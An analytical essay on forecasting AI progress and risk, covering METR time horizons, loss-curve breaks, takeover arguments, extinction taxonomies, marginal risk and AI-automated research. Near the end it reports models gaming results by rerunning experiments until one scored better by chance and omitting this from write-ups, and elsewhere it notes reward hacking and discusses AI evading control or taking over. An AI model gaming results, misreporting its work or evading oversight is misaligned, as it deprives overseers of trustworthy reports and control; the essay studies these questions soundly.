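A test that models have nearly mastered can measure little further progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a scale with no fixed top. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

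OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, measured by how long tasks take people. This does not mean that it worked alone for that long, since agents usually finish much faster than people. It also did not succeed half the time on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

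Time horizons have doubled every 196 days over the long run, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra used this trend to forecast the rest of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December. She raised the forecast to 24 hours because progress seemed to have quickened, and thought there was only a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours.

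In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Cotra gave up her forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), with ten months still to run, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. She changed her mind because the model could solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time.

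METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

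The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would shift a forecast date by only roughly eight months, because an exponential trend grows by a factor of 2.3 in little more than one doubling.

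Even if the doubling time is steady, however, some doublings may be much harder for AI than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for AI, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as those that take 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend to tasks lasting months assumes that difficulty will not level off or rise sharply in this way among longer tasks.

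### When a trend breaks

Small disagreements about a growth rate lead to large differences in long-range forecasts. If the horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 196 days, it reaches 44 hours after one year and 577 hours after three, or about three and a half months of full-time work. If it doubles every four months, the figure Newsroom America gives, it reaches 96 hours after one year and 6,144 hours after three, or about three years of full-time work. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about two after one year and more than ten after three.

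OpenAI's training loss is an example of a trend that changed abruptly. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate this loss, using the example sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate", so 50% gives 0.69 and 60% gives 0.51. The tester then averages the results over a large body of text.

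Cotra and Denain used figures for 13 OpenAI models, tested on the company's own code, and placed the break in the trend in February 2026. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the break and has risen by about 17% a year since. The estimate that loss has improved seven times faster since the break depends on how one draws the trend lines. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

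After a break like this, forecasters can't rely on the old trend and have only a few points for estimating a new one. They also need to know why the trend broke. One explanation, from gw, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed improvements all at once. If so, the rapid fall should end when the company has caught up. If AI is instead speeding up the company's research, the fall could continue or get steeper. Toby Ord has raised a third possibility, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this but noted that OpenAI had used only a small amount of test data.

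Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, which also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist found that progress on an index combining many tests had roughly doubled in speed once at each company, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. Someone looking only at whichever company was ahead could mistake these two separate changes for a single continuing acceleration.

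The break in loss did not appear in capability tests. Techkoll reported that two broad capability indexes, including METR's own, stayed on trend in early 2026. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's models had earlier become far more capable with hardly any change in loss, between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Most of that improvement came after pretraining, largely from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stressed that loss does not reflect this later training at all.

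### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but without any very large jump. If METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is about right, models reached eight hours about six months after August 2025.

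*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves explosively, also projected faster progress for its first year than actually occurred. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared it with GPT-5's results. One of the scenario's curves had models reaching a four-hour horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The scenario also had models scoring 85% on a popular programming test by the end of August, when the best actual score was about 75%.

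The gap is much larger for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extended METR's measure to September 2026 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This was 133 times the horizon he derived from OpenAI's data on its own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). He also argued that the gap was growing.

Naam has good evidence that a time horizon is a poor forecast of what an AI can do in an office, as METR warns. The tasks used to measure time horizons are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while an employee's tasks often depend on months of background knowledge. But the measure may still be accurate for the tasks it covers. Some tasks in the company data may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

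Company leaders have made some of the boldest dated predictions. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020, but it had none by the end of that year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was true inside Anthropic, though it was not true of the software industry as a whole. Musk's prediction was specific enough to be proved wrong, whereas people could argue about Amodei's because he had not said whose code he meant.

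### How far ahead people can see

Training loss is probably the easiest of these things to predict, at least for the company training the model. Kaplan wrote that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A laboratory can therefore expect a reasonable estimate of its next model's loss some months ahead. The 2026 break is a reason not to trust forecasts of loss several years ahead, especially those made by outsiders, and even a correct forecast would not tell us what skills the model will have.

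Extending the trend in benchmark scores is a good guide to the direction of progress over the next year or so and a rough guide to its speed. The timing errors in forecasts of METR's measure were large but limited. The arguments Greenblatt described were about half a year too early, and by March Cotra thought her own forecast for December was out of date. Plausible trends already differ tenfold three years ahead. METR also explains that data from the early part of an S-curve cannot settle where growth will stop, because tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

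Particular abilities are harder to forecast than loss. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. That is fair for specific skills, but forecasters can predict something about which kinds of skill will improve sooner. Developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and models have improved fastest there. A forecaster could expect models to get better at finding software flaws before they get better at choosing good research questions, without knowing exactly when either skill would become dangerous.

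The social effects of AI are hard to measure even in the present. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial from early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Test scores are not a reliable substitute for such measurements. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that the people in charge of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six leading models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. A forecaster may do well for a year or two by assuming that slow-moving quantities, such as employment across a whole economy, will not change much. But the claim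 that nobody can know still holds almost entirely for the larger effects of AI over a decade.

These errors affect how early people need to prepare. Suppose a laboratory expects its models to be able to break into well-defended networks in eighteen months, and it needs six months to build safeguards. If the capability could arrive a year earlier than forecast, the laboratory has to start building now. If it instead arrives a year later than forecast, the laboratory will have paid for safeguards that sit unused for two years.

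## Knowing the kind of danger without its course

Some people who give the gravest warnings about AI expect very capable systems to be dangerous but admit that they cannot say what the systems would do. They are describing a category risk, a danger attributed to a class of systems because of features the class has, although nobody can specify the course of events. By contrast, a laboratory that fears its models will break into networks can describe what it is preparing for, even if it gets the date wrong.

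Outside AI, people often have good reason to call something dangerous without being able to predict its course. A doctor who hears of a new virus that spreads through the air and kills a third of the people it infects knows that it is dangerous without knowing who will infect whom. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend similar reasoning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Quirk's review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". Predicting that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water is an easy call, while predicting where each of its molecules will go is a hard one. Predicting the winning lottery numbers is also a hard call, but it is easy to predict that a person with one ticket will almost certainly lose. If players choose six numbers out of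 49, only one of about 14 million combinations wins.

Easy calls can be wrong. One of the book's own examples is Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

### The chess comparison

The ice cube melts because almost every path its molecules could take ends the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known comparison instead involves a player who steers towards a result. On the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they explain that they could not predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17 without being at least as good at chess as it is, but could easily predict that it would beat them. They think that in the real world too, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will get whatever it is steering towards.

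Yudkowsky asked in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, whether this was really just ignorance. He believed that Garry Kasparov was a better player than an ordinary grandmaster, but he would have guessed the same next move for either of them. His belief still had content, because it would have been wrong if Kasparov had drawn or lost. He compared it to being driven to the airport through a strange city. The passenger cannot predict the turns, but he can predict the arrival if he knows that the driver wants him to catch his flight, plans well and knows the roads.

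In chess, the rules stay the same, everyone knows what each player wants, ratings measure the difference in skill, and one player can win only if the other loses. Advanced AI does not clearly meet any of these conditions.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the lack of fixed rules makes things worse for people. Quirk reports that they expect a superintelligence to use technology that people did not know was possible, much as the Aztecs suddenly faced guns. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argued that many real systems are chaotic, so beyond a certain point even an excellent forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, and a brilliant long-term strategy would give an AI little advantage.

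Chaos is a better objection to following a fixed plan than to adjusting course along the way, since a driver who finds a road closed can take another. But luck makes a single contest less predictable. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game has an 84% chance of winning most of a 101-game match. An AI that could try again after every failure would be like the player in the long match. If people could shut it down after one failed attempt, its advantage would help it much less.

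Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's result because he knew what Kasparov was trying to achieve. The chess inference needs this knowledge, and nobody has it about an AI that does not yet exist. The book itself argues that aliens studying early humans could hardly have predicted that those humans' descendants would prefer ice cream to any food then available, and that developers will find it just as hard to predict what a trained AI will prefer once it has more options.

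Soares answers that the goal hardly matters. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. This is the ice cube argument again, because it assumes that almost all goals lead to the same outcome. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, doubted that they do. An AI might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. States seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people in other states. If training usually gives an AI even that much concern for people, Soares's prediction fails, so his argument depends on what training does.

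Gowers used to object to an earlier step in the argument. In an unreleased three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. By October 2026 he classed his old objections as "layer-1 arguments", the ones people think of when they first consider an issue. Layer 2 consists of the usual replies, layer 3 of responses to those replies, and so on. He found it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a layer-1 argument whose answer anyone could find in seconds, and he realised that he had been doing much the same with AI. He asked those who dismiss the danger for layer-1 reasons to recognise that answers exist and that they need to respond to them. He did not try to persuade readers of any particular probability.

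One rejoinder is that Stockfish can be dangerous to an opponent without feeling any desire to win, as long as it keeps choosing moves that lead to a win. *chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a program trained to win in a narrow domain will not therefore try to win in the real world. A commenter replied that the worry was about an AI as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is among legal chess moves, not about Stockfish itself. The post's author answered that every training environment is narrower than the world.

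Researchers can test part of this exchange, but they cannot settle it by adding more replies, since a later reply is not necessarily better. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists reasons to expect goal-directed systems, including that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable and that training may produce it unintentionally. Researchers can check whether agents that learned to persist on one kind of task also persist on others.

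The difference between two players' chess ratings predicts how well each will score against the other. A player rated *D* points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)). In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal puts his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish 14's at 3549. The difference of 2,449 points gives him roughly a 1-in-1.3-million chance of winning.

He then removed some of Stockfish's pieces. When it started without a queen, he won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, it lost about half the time. Without a rook, it beat him about 20 times in a row before he drew, and he needed another 30 games to win. He concluded that a large enough advantage in resources can make up for a huge disadvantage in intelligence. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity. Readers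 objected that a clever AI would not reveal itself until it was sure of winning.

A more recent experiment shows that titotal's result depended on the program. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes public games against a program set up to play with a handicap. The program gave up its queen in return for a knight, a smaller handicap than a whole queen, but its opponents were strong masters. It scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games, in which each player had about three minutes. The organiser, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed to break even, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Kaufman expected the program to do worse with every minute added to the clock.

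The advantage people would need therefore depends on how well the AI plays from a weak position and how long people have to respond. Nobody has a rating scale for that contest. People would also have AI tools of their own, whereas a chess player may not consult a program, so Barak and Edelman thought the right comparison was between an AI with long-term plans and people helped by AI systems that do short, checkable tasks. That help would narrow the gap considerably if people could trust these systems, but Irving's worries about supervision put that in doubt.

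Barak and Edelman also argued that intelligence matters less for leaders than for specialists. On a Swedish army test, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7 on average and doctors 7.4, though the executives earned three times as much. But in the same table, executives' average scores rose with company size, from 5.8 at the smallest companies listed to 6.2 at medium-sized ones and 6.7 at the largest.

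Two chess players are directly opposed because they cannot both win, whereas people and an AI could both get much of what they want. Soares's reply about side effects also applies here, since a builder can destroy an ants' nest without being an enemy of ants. But the danger then depends on how much of the world's resources the AI uses. An AI that used 1% of the world's electricity would compete with people about as much as a new industry does. To kill people as a side effect, it would have to take most of what they live on, and they would have to be unable to stop it.

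The comparison therefore answers the demand to know exactly how an AI would win. If a system is far more capable than people, works against their interests and faces no overwhelming handicap, their inability to foresee its moves is no reason to feel safe. The comparison does not settle whether any system will meet those conditions. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, identified the open questions as how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would win, and what happens before AI surpasses people.

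### Nuclear energy in 1933

Physicists in 1933 knew that atomic nuclei contain enormous amounts of energy, but nobody knew how to release it on a large scale. That September Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". His reasoning fitted the experiments of the time, in which physicists split nuclei by firing protons at them. Almost all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it produced.

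The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way around the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons could double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be more than 10²⁴ of them, about as many as the atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not know which element would work, and his early candidates failed. Chemists in Berlin did not discover that uranium nuclei could split until the end of 1938.

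Rutherford's conclusion was right for the method he knew, but he was wrong to extend it to every method. The energy known to be in the nucleus was a good reason to investigate whether it could be released, but nobody in 1933 could have inferred from that energy that a bomb was twelve years away. Physicists have known since the 1930s that fusion powers the sun, and no power station yet sells electricity from fusion.

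Even after the discovery of fission, people found reasons not to worry. In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, discussed a 1940 *Scientific American* article titled "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". The article described a French experiment with uranium under water, in which the chain reaction died out because the neutrons moved too fast to split many more nuclei. The French physicists cautioned that this might be true only under the conditions of their experiment, but according to the article, most scientists thought it was very likely true in general.

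Sandberg proposed that such a finding can be extended if nobody can change the circumstances, if the result can be smoothly extrapolated to new circumstances, or if the thing that cannot happen is relevant to the risk. He joined these three conditions with "or", but relevance is surely always necessary, along with one of the other two. The 1940 argument was relevant but met neither of the other conditions. Engineers slowed the neutrons with materials called moderators, and they made plutonium, which fast neutrons can split.

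Chain reactions show why extrapolation can go badly wrong. Suppose each fission causes *k* further fissions on average. If *k* is 0.9, one fission leads to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, in total. If *k* is 1.1, there will be about 13,800 fissions in the hundredth generation alone. An experimenter who had only seen reactions die out might cause an explosion by making one modest improvement.

Sandberg saw the same mistake in claims that AI is too unreliable to improve itself, so that any chain reaction of self-improvement must run down. Somebody might find the equivalent of the moderator that helps sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He also thought that AI might always make things up, as some people argue, but that this would not make it safe, because people make things up too and can be dangerous.

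His examples show how a reassuring argument can fail, but they don't show that AI is close to a threshold. To show that, researchers would have to measure how much further progress each AI-made improvement produces. The conditions also apply to alarming arguments. Suppose a model cheats in laboratory tests. Anyone who infers that its successors will cheat when the stakes are higher needs a reason to think that developers cannot change the training enough to prevent it, or that the behaviour continues smoothly as models grow.

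### One more technology or a new kind of agent

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world and remained tools. They meant the title phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. They distinguished between the invention of new methods, the development of products, and the adoption and spread of those products through the economy. They expected the largest effects to take decades because each stage has its own limits on speed. They also expected people to stay in control of AI and to spend a growing share of their work controlling it.

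Both classifications allow for very capable systems, so a high score on a difficult test does little to decide between them. Other observations would be more useful:

| What to observe | If AI is one more technology | If AI is a more capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the world | They depend on organisations adopting it | Systems can cause them without being adopted |
| Failures | Mostly errors and breakdowns | Some are effective ways around a restriction |
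| Open-ended work | Systems keep needing people's direction | Systems carry out long plans with little direction |
| Control | It keeps up as capability grows | It gets harder as capability grows |

The 2026 evidence on work mostly favours the view of AI as a technology. Hong found that the leading models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, and Naam's comparison suggests that they do far worse at a laboratory's everyday research than in tests. The evidence on adoption is mixed. AI assistants spread among programmers much faster than electricity spread through the economy, but medicine has been slower to adopt AI.

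The evidence on failures points the other way. Released models still engage in reward hacking, as Irving noted. This differs from a fault like bad brakes in a car, because the model has found a way to get the score by exploiting its grader. Reward hacking is still far from seeking power, and someone who regards AI as normal technology can call it a defect that better engineering will remove. That argument will be harder to defend if the defect survives several more generations of models, particularly if they also get better at hiding it.

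Slow adoption only weakly supports the view that AI is one more technology, because people who expect AI to become a dangerous agent mostly don't think it is one yet. Suppose a person gives the two views equal credence and thinks slow adoption in 2026 was 90% likely if AI is one more technology and 60% likely if it will become a more capable agent. After seeing slow adoption, her credence in the technology view should rise from 50% to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

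Narayanan and Kapoor called their prediction a median outcome and said they did not know what would come after the world they described. They thought looking further ahead was as futile as trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. That is reasonable if AI changes slowly enough for people to look again later, as they expect. But that pace is disputed, and the abrupt change in OpenAI's loss curve is some reason to doubt it. Their main practical argument doesn't depend on how fast AI changes. They wrote that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse, so misclassifying AI is dangerous in either direction.

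### Sorting the extinction scenarios

The chess comparison concerns an AI that works against people, but people could also die because of what other people do with AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. Tsimerman is the Fields medallist who founded the institute that Gowers advises. The classification has five categories: one for killing that nobody intends, and four for killing intended by a state, another institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. Every possible event of this kind fits at least one category.

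A story illustrates each category. In the first, about unintended harm, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve. In the second, governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when fixed "red lines" are crossed, and one small violation starts a world war. In the third, a robotics company at war with governments vaccinates its own staff and then releases a pathogen. In the fourth, terrorists rehearse a global attack in a simulated world until it works. In the last, a social media AI bribes an employee to steal a more capable system, and the two systems eventually use humans as raw material.

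Only the last category requires an AI that means to kill. *TASRA* (2023), Critch's earlier classification with Stuart Russell, likewise sorted risks by whose actions lead to them, and by whether those actors act together and deliberately. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argued that AI might conceivably cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. Refuting the chess comparison therefore does not refute the arguments for other routes to disaster.

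The five categories cover every possibility, but that is no evidence that any of them is likely. One could sort the ways bicycles might lead to human extinction into the same categories, and all five could be practically empty. The classification is useful because each category depends on different facts. To judge the danger from automated retaliation, one would look at how far armies have handed over decisions to attack to machines, which has little to do with whether an AI has goals of its own.

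The stories are only illustrations. The starvation story has humanoid robots becoming common from 2027. If they don't, the story will be wrong, but a machine economy could still displace people later or in another way. Quirk similarly worried that readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book may think they have answered its main argument by finding fault with the details of its long takeover story. But if a failed story can never count against a claim about the kind of danger, something else must be able to.

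### What a category claim needs

"AI is dangerous" is too vague to test. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) used a standard formula in which risk is the hazard multiplied by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. In warnings of extinction, the exposure is all human life, but the hazard is often just "AI", a term he considered far too imprecise for the purpose.

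A claim that a class of systems is dangerous has to name features that make it dangerous and distinguish it from harmless things. "Powerful" and "new" are not enough, because they also describe MRI scanners. A better claim would be that AI agents are dangerous if they can pursue a task for weeks, look for ways around restrictions and copy themselves to other computers. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that if people are going to create something that could end civilisation if it "tried", they should ask why it *wouldn't* be dangerous. This is a fair question about a system with the features that would let it succeed, but someone has to name those features first.

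There must also be evidence that the systems have the features, or that developers are on course to build systems that do. Physicists had such evidence in 1933 for the energy in the nucleus because they had measured it. Researchers can measure how long AI agents work without help and how often they evade a restriction, then check whether the two figures rise together as models improve. An agent that can do each of these things in a separate test may still be unable to combine them.

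Finally, the person making the claim should say in advance what would count against it. Extinction cannot serve as the test, since nobody would be left to record the result. Someone who believes that capable agents will defeat human control could predict that agents' attempts to evade it will succeed more often as they improve, even when people use weaker AI systems to watch them. If several generations of more capable agents evaded control less often in demanding tests, that would count against the claim, unless the agents had learned to recognise the tests. Someone who believes that AI is a normal technology could predict the opposite, and would have to reconsider if control kept failing more often as agents improved.

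## Mechanisms and what they add

People who regard a class of AI systems as dangerous also need to know which harms to expect and where they could intervene. For that they need a mechanism, a chain of causes from a capability to a harm, stated clearly enough that someone can examine each link. "AI will help criminals" is too vague to examine. A more useful claim is that a ransomware gang will use an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, lock its computers and demand payment, forcing the hospital to cancel surgery.

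For this to happen, some AI system must have the necessary skill, the gang must be able to use it, and the gang must manage the rest of the crime. The hospital's defences must then fail badly enough to hurt patients. Different evidence bears on each link:

| Link | Evidence that would raise the estimate | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: an agent can break into the network | It succeeds against realistic copies of hospital systems | It succeeds only when testers point out the flaw |
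| Holder: which system has the skill | A model that anyone can download has it | Only an unreleased model has it |
| Access: the gang can use that system | People easily get round its safeguards | The company checks its customers and catches misuse |
| Obstacles: the gang can do the rest | The agent can also run the later stages | Gangs that break in often fail to collect the money |
| Defences: the hospital cannot stop the attack | Hospitals take months to install repairs | Hospitals find the flaws first and keep offline backups |
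| Harm: patients suffer | Earlier attacks forced hospitals to cancel operations | Staff can work safely on paper for a week |

Laboratories mostly test the first link, breaking in. Hospital technicians know more than laboratories do about backups, and the police know more about why gangs fail. A high score on a hacking test is a reason to worry more, but a better hacking tool may change little if gangs already break in easily and struggle to collect the money.

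### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a technology is the harm it adds beyond what people can do with existing tools. For example, ransomware gangs attacked hospitals before they had AI agents, so only the harm that agents add to such attacks counts as marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied this standard to models that anyone can download, and concluded that the research available at the time was not good enough to measure their marginal risk.

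Suppose gangs with ordinary tools disrupt 40 hospitals a year and gangs with AI agents would disrupt 50, so the marginal risk is 10 hospitals a year. If hospitals also use agents to repair their systems and the total falls to 35, the marginal risk is negative, even though some of the 35 attacks relied on AI.

The measured increase in harm depends on the baseline. A company might compare each new model with the models already on sale and find each time that it adds only 10% to the harm. After ten releases, the harm would be about 2.6 times its original level, though no single release looked important. A government would do better to compare the present both with last year and with a world that has none of these models.

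### Novices in a biology laboratory

Measuring marginal risk directly requires a comparison group that doesn't use the technology. Researchers have run trials with such a group on one of the most discussed dangers of AI, that chatbots might help untrained people produce a dangerous virus. Models answer written questions about biology very well, but nobody knew how much this would help a beginner in a laboratory.

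*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, held between June and August 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI chatbots. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

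Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with chatbots and 55% without. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated that chatbots made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

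A second trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used only computer-based tasks. Novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

Together, the trials suggest that AI could give a beginner a great deal of knowledge in 2025 but much less practical skill. Anyone who had assumed that the knowledge would bring the skill should have lowered their estimate of the danger, though it is less clear by how much. Only nine people finished the main sequence, so the first trial cannot rule out that chatbots doubled a novice's chance of doing so. It also tested models that are now more than a year old, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might make better use of the same advice. Researchers can repeat the trial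 with newer models, and people who disagree about the danger can say beforehand what result would change their minds.

### How much AI research AI does

People can break the claim that "nobody can know what self-improving AI will be able to do" into parts, though they can't test it in a controlled trial. Self-improving here means that AI systems do some of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research. How far this goes depends on how much of the research AI performs, what slows the rest, and how much progress additional research produces. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe a wide split, with some observers expecting full automation and a rapid acceleration, and others expecting little more than an extension of existing software tools.

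OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains some of the best public evidence on the first question. In October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success varied greatly with the work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

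The 46% covers only tasks that people chose to hand over, so it does not measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI performs. Anthropic came closer to measuring such a share when it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with tasks weighted by how long people would take to do them. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings. Epoch AI has made a first attempt at a common measure by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one.

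Agents do much worse when they have to carry out a whole project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised chips, without internet access, and asked them to invent a training technique better than a strong existing one. They compared the results with a technique human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen it. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

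The models also reran almost identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 barely mentioned this in its write-up, and Sol left it out. Newer models that had apparently memorised the human paper still did not fully match its result, which suggests that they struggle to carry out ideas, not just to come up with them.

This was a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving exceptionally fast. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most evaluations are limited to narrow tasks with easily verified results, so they leave out the kind of work this task tested. A company's estimate of AI's share should therefore go up if agents start finishing projects like Owen and Bye's, with honest write-ups, and go down if checking the agents' work takes up most of the time people save by using them.

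### What holds research up

Speeding up part of a job helps less than one might expect. If AI does a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI does 60% of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the factor would be only 2.5. A reader of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, made the same point about programming. If coding is half the work, and each half is useless without the other, no improvement in coding can more than double the output.

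How much automation speeds up AI research depends heavily on the last few per cent of the work. If AI did 95% of the work instantly, research would go 20 times as fast, and at 99% it would go 100 times as fast. People who agree that AI will do "nearly all" AI research can therefore still disagree fivefold about how fast it will go.

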